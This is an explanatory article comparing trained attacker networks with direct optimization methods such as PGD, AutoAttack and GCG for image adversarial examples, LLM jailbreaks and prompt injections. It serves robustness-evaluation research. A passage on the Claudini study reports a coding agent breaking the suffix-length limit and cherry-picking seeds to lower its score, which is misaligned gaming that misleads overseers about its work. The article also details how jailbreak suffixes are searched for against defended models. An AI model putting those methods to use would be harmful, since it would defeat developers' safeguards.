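# Trained attack generators compared with direct optimization of adversarial inputs

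## Two ways to find an input that makes a model fail

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a neural network fail, such as a photograph that a classifier labels wrongly or a prompt that gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions. Researchers look for such inputs to measure how robust a model is, and sometimes to add them to its training data. They have two main ways to find one. In direct optimization, the researcher changes one input step by step until the model under attack (the target) fails, then starts afresh on the next input. The other way is to train a second network, called a trained attacker, to generate attacks. Training can take a lot of computation, but afterwards the network can generate attacks for thousands of inputs with little more. Trained attackers are usually thought to find more diverse but weaker attacks than direct optimization does.

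### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The oldest case is the adversarial example for classifiers, an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and credits two groups with showing in 2013 that gradient-based optimization finds such examples for neural networks. Researchers define how close the resemblance must be with a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, let each pixel value change by at most 10 in images whose largest value is around 250, a change that people can hardly see. The attacker may seek any wrong label or a particular one, which is harder.

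A jailbreak is an attack on a language model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The attacker is the user, who starts with a request the model refuses, such as one for a convincing phishing email, and looks for a rewording or surrounding text that gets the model to comply. Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of the pixel budget. They can be long and look nothing like the original request, although some researchers cap their length or require them to read like ordinary text.

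In a prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model mixed with someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect injection, since the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. It works because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can optimize the hidden line with much the same search as for a jailbreak.

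### Access and attack success rate

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, so they can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. NIST calls anything in between gray-box.

Both direct optimization and trained attackers can be white-box or black-box. NIST describes direct attacks that estimate an image classifier's gradients from its scores alone, and adds that recent black-box methods of various kinds can succeed with relatively few queries, typically fewer than 1,000. Among trained attackers, Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, passed error signals back through the target's weights during training, whereas *All you need to break LLMs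 are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) presents Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains a language-model attacker using only the target's replies. Comparing a white-box optimizer with a black-box trained attacker therefore measures the effect of access along with other differences between them.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of inputs or goals on which it works. This figure means little without the number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. A method that resamples the target's replies under many settings scored 0.89, and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a direct attack that uses gradients to choose token substitutions, scored 0.31. However, the resampling method was scored on the best of 392 replies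 per goal, and GCG on a single reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests with no attack applied to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once, though many of the requests were fairly innocuous.

Some reports now state the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, gave the success rate of prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 as 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The number of attempts matters here because a trained attacker can make more of them with little extra computation.

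An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which is easy to check. With language models, a judge has to decide whether a reply is really harmful, and this judge is usually another model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The test was harsh because people labeled only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the judges' errors also differed by attack. Best-of-N, which randomly perturbs a request thousands of times and keeps the most promising reply, benefited especially from judges that mistook harmless replies for harmful ones.

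Uneven errors of this kind can produce a difference where none exists. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, and the true success rate is α, then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two attackers on one target.

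### The two problems side by side

Write x for an input, and d for what the attacker does to it: a pattern of pixel changes, or the text that goes around a request. Let L(x, d) be a score that rises as the target fails more badly, such as a classifier's error on the correct label or a judge's rating of how harmful a reply is. Only values of d within the budget count. The two problems are then:

- **Direct optimization**, solved separately for each x: max over d of L(x, d).
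- **Trained attacker**, solved once for many x: max over w of the average over x of L(x, g_w(x)).

Here g_w is the attacker network with weights w, and g_w(x) is the attack it outputs for x. The unknown in the first problem is the attack itself, while in the second it is the set of weights w, often millions of them. After training, an image attacker produces its output in a single run of the network, called a forward pass. A language-model attacker samples its text randomly, so it can give a different attack for the same goal each time, and the average in its objective also covers those samples.

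The second problem is an instance of amortized optimization, which *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes in general terms. Amortizing here means training a network once so that it can solve many similar optimization problems quickly, which spreads the compute used in training across all of them. Amos's example is a small image-compression model whose trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Those times exclude training. If training takes T units of compute, a direct search takes c per input and the trained network takes e per input, then the trained attacker uses less compute in total only after T / (c − e) inputs.

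The output g_w(x) is always one of the values of d that the direct search could have chosen, so a trained attacker can never beat a perfect direct optimizer on any input. Its average shortfall relative to that optimizer is called the amortization gap. Actual optimizers stop early or get stuck, and then we have to measure which attacker is stronger.

### Four differences in one comparison

When a paper compares GCG or PGD (projected gradient descent, the standard direct attack on image classifiers) with a trained attacker, several things change at once. Two of them are what the search changes, and how many inputs share the thing that it finds. They can vary independently:

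| | The result serves one input | Many inputs share the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The search changes the input** | PGD, run afresh on each image | One perturbation added to every image |
| **The search changes a network's weights** | A network trained for a single input | A trained attacker |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the shared perturbation in the top right. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), its only technical difference from an ordinary adversarial perturbation is that a single vector has to work for all inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their vector from 10,000 training images, without using an attack network, and then added it to 50,000 images not used in the search. With the budget of 10, it changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the classifier. So sharing a perturbation across inputs doesn't necessarily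 make an attack weak, at least against classifiers without defenses.

A trained attacker would also produce a shared perturbation if its network ignored the input. Baluja and Fischer found that one of their networks had learned to add roughly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every photograph. The two right-hand cells of the table are therefore less distinct in practice than they appear.

The bottom-left cell, where a network is trained to attack a single input, gives up the savings that are the reason for training an attacker, but it is useful for working out causes. Such a network makes no compromise between inputs, and if it is flexible enough to output any permitted d, its best possible score equals that of direct optimization. Any difference between its attacks and PGD's would then have to come from the route the search takes through the weights. Few experiments fall in this cell.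 IHO can train an attacker for a single goal, but to save money, its experiments used one attacker per target, trained across all 60 training goals.

Attack methods also differ in whether they use feedback from the target during the attack. PGD evaluates the target at every step, so it fits each attack to the target's behavior on that input. Baluja and Fischer's networks, once trained, run without access to the target. Amos calls such models fully amortized, and calls models that still evaluate the objective while solving a new problem semi-amortized. The distinction is less clear for language-model attackers. If a researcher samples 512 prompts from a trained attacker, tries them all and counts the attack as successful when any one works, the target's replies are used to select among the prompts, even though no prompt is revised in response to them.

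The attacker may also know a great deal before anyone trains it to attack. PGD begins with nothing except the target's gradients. A language-model attacker begins with what it absorbed from an enormous body of text, including how people phrase requests and what tends to come before a compliant answer. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* allows a rough estimate of what this is worth, because it includes an attack called Inpainting, which uses the same kind of pretrained model as IHO with no attack training. On 40 goals that IHO had not trained on, with 512 tries per goal and a strict threshold on an automated judge, the success rates were:

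| Target | GCG | Inpainting (no attack training) | IHO (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B with the circuit-breakers defense | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

On the defended model, the pretrained attacker achieved about a third of the trained attacker's success without further training, while GCG had no success. Training therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between IHO and GCG. Prior knowledge alone doesn't explain it either, because the pretrained attacker did worse than GCG on the undefended model.

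### The claim, in two halves

The claim under test is that trained attackers find more diverse but weaker attacks than direct optimization does. Both halves have a loose precedent in Baluja and Fischer. They called optimizers "much slower and more powerful", but they were comparing them with quick gradient methods, not with trained networks. They based their claim of "exceptional diversity" for their own networks on example images pooled from several networks with different designs.

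Evidence that trained attackers are "weaker" than direct optimization would be a lower success rate, or a larger perturbation for the same success rate, on the same target and inputs with the same access, budget, number of tries and judge. The budget alone can decide the result: one of Baluja and Fischer's attackers on handwritten digits went from 69% success to 96% when they relaxed the penalty for altering the image. The direct optimizer must also run until further steps no longer help, because otherwise the trained attacker could win only because the optimizer stopped too soon. Whether to count the computation used to train the attacker depends on how many inputs it will be used on, so it is useful to report totals with and without training. If a trained attacker did better under these conditions, that would be evidence against the claim.

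"More diverse" can refer to attacks on different inputs or to repeated attacks on the same one. Either way, only successful attacks should count, because random noise would otherwise score as highly diverse. Each run of a direct optimizer yields one attack, so a fair comparison needs many runs from different random starting points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five different universal perturbations for one classifier just by shuffling the order of the images. No pair had a normalized inner product above 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, yet the researchers remarked that all five showed a similar pattern. The number of distinct perturbations could easily differ from the number of distinct weaknesses in the target, and the number of weaknesses is more useful to someone who wants to repair it.

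The trained attacker's objective, as written above, does not reward variety. A network that always produced the single best attack for each input would maximize it. If trained attackers do turn out to produce more diverse attacks, the variety must come from something outside the formula, such as what the network had already learned or how far it was trained.

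## How direct optimization works on pixels and on tokens

Direct optimizers often miss the best possible attack. The search error is how far an optimizer falls short of that attack on a given input. For some image classifiers, researchers can show that this error is tiny on average. For language models, it was large when the first reliable attacks appeared in 2023, and newer optimizers have since found many attacks that earlier ones missed.

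### PGD on images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to train classifiers that withstand attack. They wrote this as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, y for the correct label of image x, and L for the classifier's error. The inner problem is the direct attack on one image. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the worst attack does less damage, which researchers call adversarial training. PGD is a method for the inner problem, and works like this:

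1. Start from a random perturbation d within the budget.
2. Run the classifier on x + d and compute the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network gives a slope for every pixel value at once.
4. Move every pixel value by the same small step α, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
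5. Project back into the budget, by cutting any change larger than the limit ε down to ε.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the best result.

Steps 3 to 5 fit on one line:

d ← clip(d + α × sign(gradient of L), −ε, ε)

The method uses only the sign of the slope for each pixel because the budget limits each pixel separately. If the loss were linear near the current image, moving every pixel by the full step in the direction of its sign would raise the loss the most. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the step is 2. A pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four upward steps, and the projection would undo a fifth step.

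The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. It requires less computation, but according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that it underestimates how vulnerable a classifier is.

The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could still stop at a poor one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The peaks were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, so a direct optimizer can find many different attacks of similar strength on a single image. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Eight years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025)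 still described PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### What AutoAttack added

Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than it looks, because if something about a network makes its gradients useless, every restart will fail in the same way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that this had happened to a number of published defenses.

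One cause was the cross-entropy loss. A classifier turns a raw score for each label into probabilities, and if the correct label's score is 200 above the rest, the other probabilities are so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein found a network where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

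Their replacement loss divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Their version, Auto-PGD, also drops the fixed step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best perturbation found so far.

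AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks with the same settings and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks. In the most extreme case, a network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.

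AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for this kind of robustness (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 labels, it gives an average that Bunzel calculated from the same leaderboard (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

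| Images and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 defended networks | 73.12% | 46.69% |

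The two leaders date from 2024 and 2023, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists both in first place. MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network, scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%) but ranks second because an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%.

For most networks, nobody knows how many more images a perfect attacker could break than AutoAttack does. Two networks, however, come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a certain share of images. AutoAttack left one with 93.96% accuracy on handwritten digits, where the proof guarantees 93.32%, and the other with 32.64% on CIFAR-10, where the proof guarantees 32.24%. A perfect attacker could therefore lower accuracy by at most another 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, which may also make them unusually easy to evaluate.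 On a network with a less conventional design, one more restart of Auto-PGD and 30 of Square Attack cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### GCG on text

On a language model, the search needs a score that a computer can evaluate at every step, and the harm in a full reply is hard to score that way. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler target. Its attack, GCG, searches for a suffix to the user's request that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. The idea is that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. Without the restatement, the search could settle on a suffix that gets the model to agree by telling it to ignore the request and do something harmless.

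If the desired opening consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

L = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₘ)]

where each probability depends on the request, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce the opening.

The suffix has 20 tokens, and GCG replaces one of them per step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Llama 2 uses, there are about 640,000 possible replacements. Testing them all would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. Each token is represented as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the place of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to those numbers estimates how the loss would change if each of the other tokens were used instead. GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each of the 20 positions and picks 512 replacements at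 random from these 5,120. It then runs the model on all 512 new suffixes to get their true losses. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps, which takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations of the model for one suffix, plus 500 gradient calculations. A 100-step run of Auto-PGD on an image needs only 200 passes through a network that is usually far smaller. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) timed GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat at an average of 20.6 minutes per request on one A100 graphics processor, even though the search stopped as soon as it succeeded. At that speed, their set of 520 requests would take more than seven days.

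GCG was nevertheless a large advance. Zou and colleagues tested whether it could make a model output an exact harmful string. It succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna 7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded on 25% and 3% with the same number of evaluations per step. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there.

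### Why gradients help less with tokens

A gradient describes the slope at one point, so it predicts the effect of small changes well and large changes badly. PGD can take steps as small as necessary and recalculates the gradient after each one. A token replacement can't be made smaller, because in the list-of-numbers representation every token is equally far from every other and the points in between don't correspond to any text. Auto-PGD's remedy of halving the step therefore can't be used on tokens. The gradient for each position is also calculated with the other 19 tokens held fixed, so the shortlist can become outdated after a single replacement.

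This argument is based on how the method works, not on a measurement of the gradient's accuracy. But it fits GCG's design. GCG uses nearly all its computation to check the token swaps that the gradient ranks highest, and it could skip those checks and take the top swap if the gradient's estimates were reliable.

The attacker also has fewer possible inputs to choose from on text. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image can set 3,072 color values, each to one of up to 17 levels within the usual perturbation limit, which gives about 12,500 bits of choice. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 300 bits. Working attacks may therefore be rarer on text, although a longer suffix would give the attacker more options.

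The loss is also less closely connected to the attacker's goal for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier is wrong whenever some other label scores higher than the correct one, but a language model can produce the desired opening and then refuse, or comply in different wording. When Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against four models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, while the loss kept falling. The measure of success was sometimes crude too. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot", so a meaningless reply could pass.

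Results on Llama 2 7B Chat show how far GCG was from a perfect optimizer. GCG succeeded on 56% of 100 requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each. When it searched for one suffix to serve 25 requests at once, that suffix worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 others. The separate searches could have chosen the same suffix, so they should have done at least as well. Either they failed to find good suffixes or they found ones with a low loss that didn't produce compliance. The shared search used more computation, however, since it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests.

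### Better searches over tokens

A continuous relaxation avoids the discreteness of tokens for most of the search. Each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of tokens, which an optimizer can change gradually, much as PGD changes a pixel. At the end of the search, each mixture has to become a single token. The nearest token is often far from the mixture, so the loss jumps. Two methods of this general kind, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the exact target strings in Zou and colleagues' tests.

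Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by making the mixtures narrower as the search succeeds. Their method, adaptive dense-to-sparse optimization (ADC), limits each mixture to about

S = e^(number of tokens in the desired opening that the model still gets wrong)

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which leaves the search almost unrestricted. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token. When S is not a whole number, some positions get one more token than others. The limit therefore tightens only as the number of wrong tokens falls. With this adaptive limit, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of the 520 requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 62.3% with a fixed limit of two tokens and none with a fixed limit of three.

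GCG's success rate on the same requests was 53.8%. ADC used 93% of GCG's maximum computation, divided among 16 starting points, and took about half the time. On two models with weaker defenses, both methods succeeded more than 98% of the time. ADC depended heavily on momentum, which carries over the direction of earlier steps. Without it, ADC's success rate on Llama 2 fell to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a gradient at a single point helps little under the limit on mixtures.

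The exact-string task helps separate the two possible explanations for GCG's failures, because its loss measures the goal itself. On Llama 2, plain ADC succeeded on 32.6% of the strings and GCG on 41.3%. A combined version, which runs ADC and then improves its best suffix with 100 steps of GCG, reached 75.4% with two-thirds of GCG's computation. So for at least 34% of the strings, a working 20-token suffix existed that GCG failed to find. The search caused these failures, whatever faults the loss has in jailbreaking. The combined version also succeeded on 26.5% of requests to a model adversarially trained against token-level attacks, where GCG succeeded on 0%, so part of that model's apparent robustness came from a weak attack, as with the broken image defenses.

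Researchers have since automated the search for better optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents, mostly running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results. Each agent wrote a new attack algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, read the score and tried again. This is still direct optimization, because the agents produced optimization code, not attack text, and the algorithm still had to search for each suffix.

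One set of runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests not used to develop the algorithms, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best new algorithm 80%. In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms that forced three small models to output random tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms, without further development, for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded in 82%.

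Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas. The best Claude-written algorithm from the random-token task builds on ADC, and when Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents' new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as randomly changing a few tokens. Some of their apparent progress was false. In one run, the agent lengthened the suffix beyond the allowed limit and tried many random seeds, which lowered the loss on the development example but didn't help on new ones.

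On random tokens held back for testing, automatic tuning alone cut the loss of one of the strongest published methods from 4.02 to 2.45, and the best Claude-written algorithm reached 0.26. A trained attacker that beats GCG at its 2023 settings may therefore still be weaker than today's direct optimizers.

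## Networks trained to perturb images

Image classifiers should be the easiest place to compare trained attackers with direct optimization, because both can work within the same pixel budget and success can be measured without a judge. Few of the published comparisons are fair. AdvGAN and AT-GAN, two attack networks from 2018 and 2019, scored better than PGD on defended classifiers, but AdvGAN was compared with an unspecified version of PGD on a dataset where simple versions do badly, and AT-GAN had no pixel budget. In the closest comparison at an equal budget, trained attackers were slightly weaker than PGD on defended classifiers and clearly weaker on an undefended one.

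### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer trained networks that take in an image and output an altered version, which the target should assign to a label chosen in advance. Training adjusts the attack network's weights w to minimize

average over x of [ β × distance(g_w(x), x) + distance(f(g_w(x)), r(f(x))) ]

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the target gives to each label. The first part is a penalty for altering the image, and β sets its weight. The second part is a penalty for any difference between the target's output on the altered image and r(f(x)), the output the attacker wants. Both use ordinary straight-line distance.

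For r, Baluja and Fischer used a "reranking" function, which sets the chosen label's value to 1.5 times the highest probability, leaves the other values alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose an image shows a 3, the target gives probabilities of 0.80 to 3, 0.15 to 8 and 0.05 to 7, and the chosen label is 7. The value for 7 becomes 1.20, and rescaling gives 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The simplest choice of r would give the chosen label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Reranking keeps the other labels in order, so the network should need to change the image less. But the loss also penalizes the network for fooling the target by a wider margin than this, so these attackers were not trained to be as strong as possible.

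Baluja and Fischer tried two designs. One reconstructs the whole image, like an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), and adds the attack to the copy. The other computes a perturbation and adds it to the original.

They tested the redrawing design on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. For each setting they trained ten networks, one for each digit they wanted the classifier to output wrongly. The table gives the average success rates for three architectures.

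| Attack network | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, fully connected output | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional throughout | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

As β falls, the attacks succeed more often, but the digits look less like the originals. At the highest β, the networks failed to turn any 0 into a 1. When an attack succeeded, the reranking kept the original digit in second place 92% to 98% of the time.

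β is a price on distortion, though, and doesn't cap the change to any one image. Two networks with the same β can distort their images by different amounts, so these success rates can't be set beside those of PGD at a fixed budget. Another experiment shows how much extra distortion can buy. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 digits through all ten networks separately, and for 283 of them every network succeeded. They then applied the ten networks in sequence, each to the previous one's output, and the number rose to 741. Each pass had faded the original digit a little more, and by the end most images were unrecognizable.

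The attacks also worked much less well on classifiers they weren't trained against. One set of networks succeeded 82.5% of the time on its own target, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four other MNIST classifiers. The success rate was 15.7% on one of the four that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once helped. The attacks then succeeded 83% to 94% of the time on those three, and 35% and 64% of the time on the two left out.

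For larger photographs, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then one of the best ImageNet classifiers. They trained a separate network for each of four labels and tested each on 1,000 images.

| Design | Attack network's size (parameters) | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws the image | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redraws the image | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
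| Redraws the image | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Adds a perturbation | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Adds a perturbation | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

Bigger networks weren't consistently better. The first and fourth rows use the same architecture, and redrawing did better than the additive approach on all four labels. But the redrawing networks changed much more of each image, while the additive ones barely changed most pixels and made large changes in a small region. The near-zero results for volcano are odd, because Baluja and Fischer used volcano to choose the training settings. Each network had only 6,400 training steps, so longer training might have improved these results.

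### Where the variety came from

Baluja and Fischer contrasted the diversity of their attacks with the "noise" that earlier methods add to every image. Their evidence is a figure of successful attacks, picked at random for each of the four labels from the output of several networks. In one, a network darkened the lines on the tarmac in a picture of a space shuttle to get the label "zebra." In another, a network got "volcano" for a dog by putting orange specks on its face, leaving the background unchanged.

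However, three of the six attacks enlarged in the figure come from the 12.8-million-parameter redrawing design, two from the 3.8-million-parameter one, and one from the large additive design, so at least some of the variety comes from differences between designs. The paper has no numerical measure of diversity and no direct attacks on the same photographs for comparison.

How much a single network varied its perturbations depended on its design. The redrawing networks altered each image differently, but both additive networks learned to "mostly ignore the input" and put nearly the same perturbation on every image, such as the soccer ball described earlier. Baluja and Fischer suggest that the largest network did this because its last layer has a separate weight for every pixel and color, so it can easily store one fixed picture. The loss also encouraged this, since a patch in a corner disturbs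 the ranking of the other labels less than a change to the main object does.

These networks also have no random input, so a network outputs the same attack every time for the same image. Producing ten different attacks on one image, all aimed at the same label, therefore requires training ten networks. PGD can produce them by starting from ten random points.

### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which adds a second network called a discriminator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation, and its loss has three parts:

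L = L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge

L_adv is the gap between the target model's highest score for any other label and its score for the label the attacker wants, and it is zero once the attacker's label scores highest. L_GAN penalizes images that the discriminator classifies as altered. L_hinge penalizes only perturbations larger than a chosen size c.

Xiao and colleagues measured what the hinge penalty and the discriminator contribute on MNIST, limiting every pixel change to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's, the success rate was 86.2%. Replacing the plain size penalty with the hinge raised it to 91.1%, which makes sense because the hinge doesn't penalize changes below a set size. Adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. This gain is more surprising because the discriminator is meant to make images look realistic. It may have made training smoother,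 but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

On 100 larger photographs, AdvGAN fooled the classifier every time with changes of at most 0.01. When Xiao and colleagues asked people whether the original or the altered image looked more realistic, people chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

AdvGAN can also attack a target model that the attacker can only query. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of the target on its outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. With a copy trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded on 10.3% of CIFAR-10 images for one target. They then alternated between training the generator and updating the copy with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images. Success rose to 78.5%, apparently because the first copy had poorly predicted the target's outputs on altered images.

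The main evidence that AdvGAN is stronger than direct optimization comes from a public challenge to attack an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand PGD. Under the same pixel limit, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.66%, a slower optimization-based attack to 91.69%, and AdvGAN to 88.93%. But Xiao and colleagues don't report how many steps or restarts they used for PGD, which matters a lot on MNIST. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum reaches much lower losses there than Auto-PGD does, and breaks fewer images. So AdvGAN did beat a direct optimizer, but that optimizer may have fallen far short of the best perturbation within the pixel limit.

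Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on 15 combinations of classifier and defense, and it beat both FGSM (the single-step fast gradient sign method) and the optimization-based attack in 14 of them. They tested transfer by creating all the attacks for undefended classifiers and then trying them on the defended versions. None of the methods did well, and AdvGAN's best result was 29.47%.

### AT-GAN

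Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, dropped the original image. They first trained an ordinary GAN to draw images of a requested label from random noise. They then trained a copy of its generator further to make the target misclassify its images and to keep each image close to what the original generator would draw from the same noise. AT-GAN can therefore produce as many different attacks as there are noise inputs, which Baluja and Fischer's networks can't.

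Wang and colleagues reported that AT-GAN fooled defended classifiers far more often than PGD did. Against one MNIST classifier adversarially trained on an iterative attack like PGD, AT-GAN succeeded 91.4% of the time and PGD 5.9%. Against the undefended version of that classifier, PGD did slightly better than AT-GAN, at 100% to 98.7%.

The comparison gave AT-GAN much more freedom than PGD. PGD had 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while AT-GAN had no limit because it generates a new image instead of altering an existing one. Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small changes to real images, so it isn't surprising that newly generated images fool it. Some of the classifier's errors may also be reasonable answers, because the experiment takes the correct label to be the digit specified to the generator, even if the image looks more like another digit.

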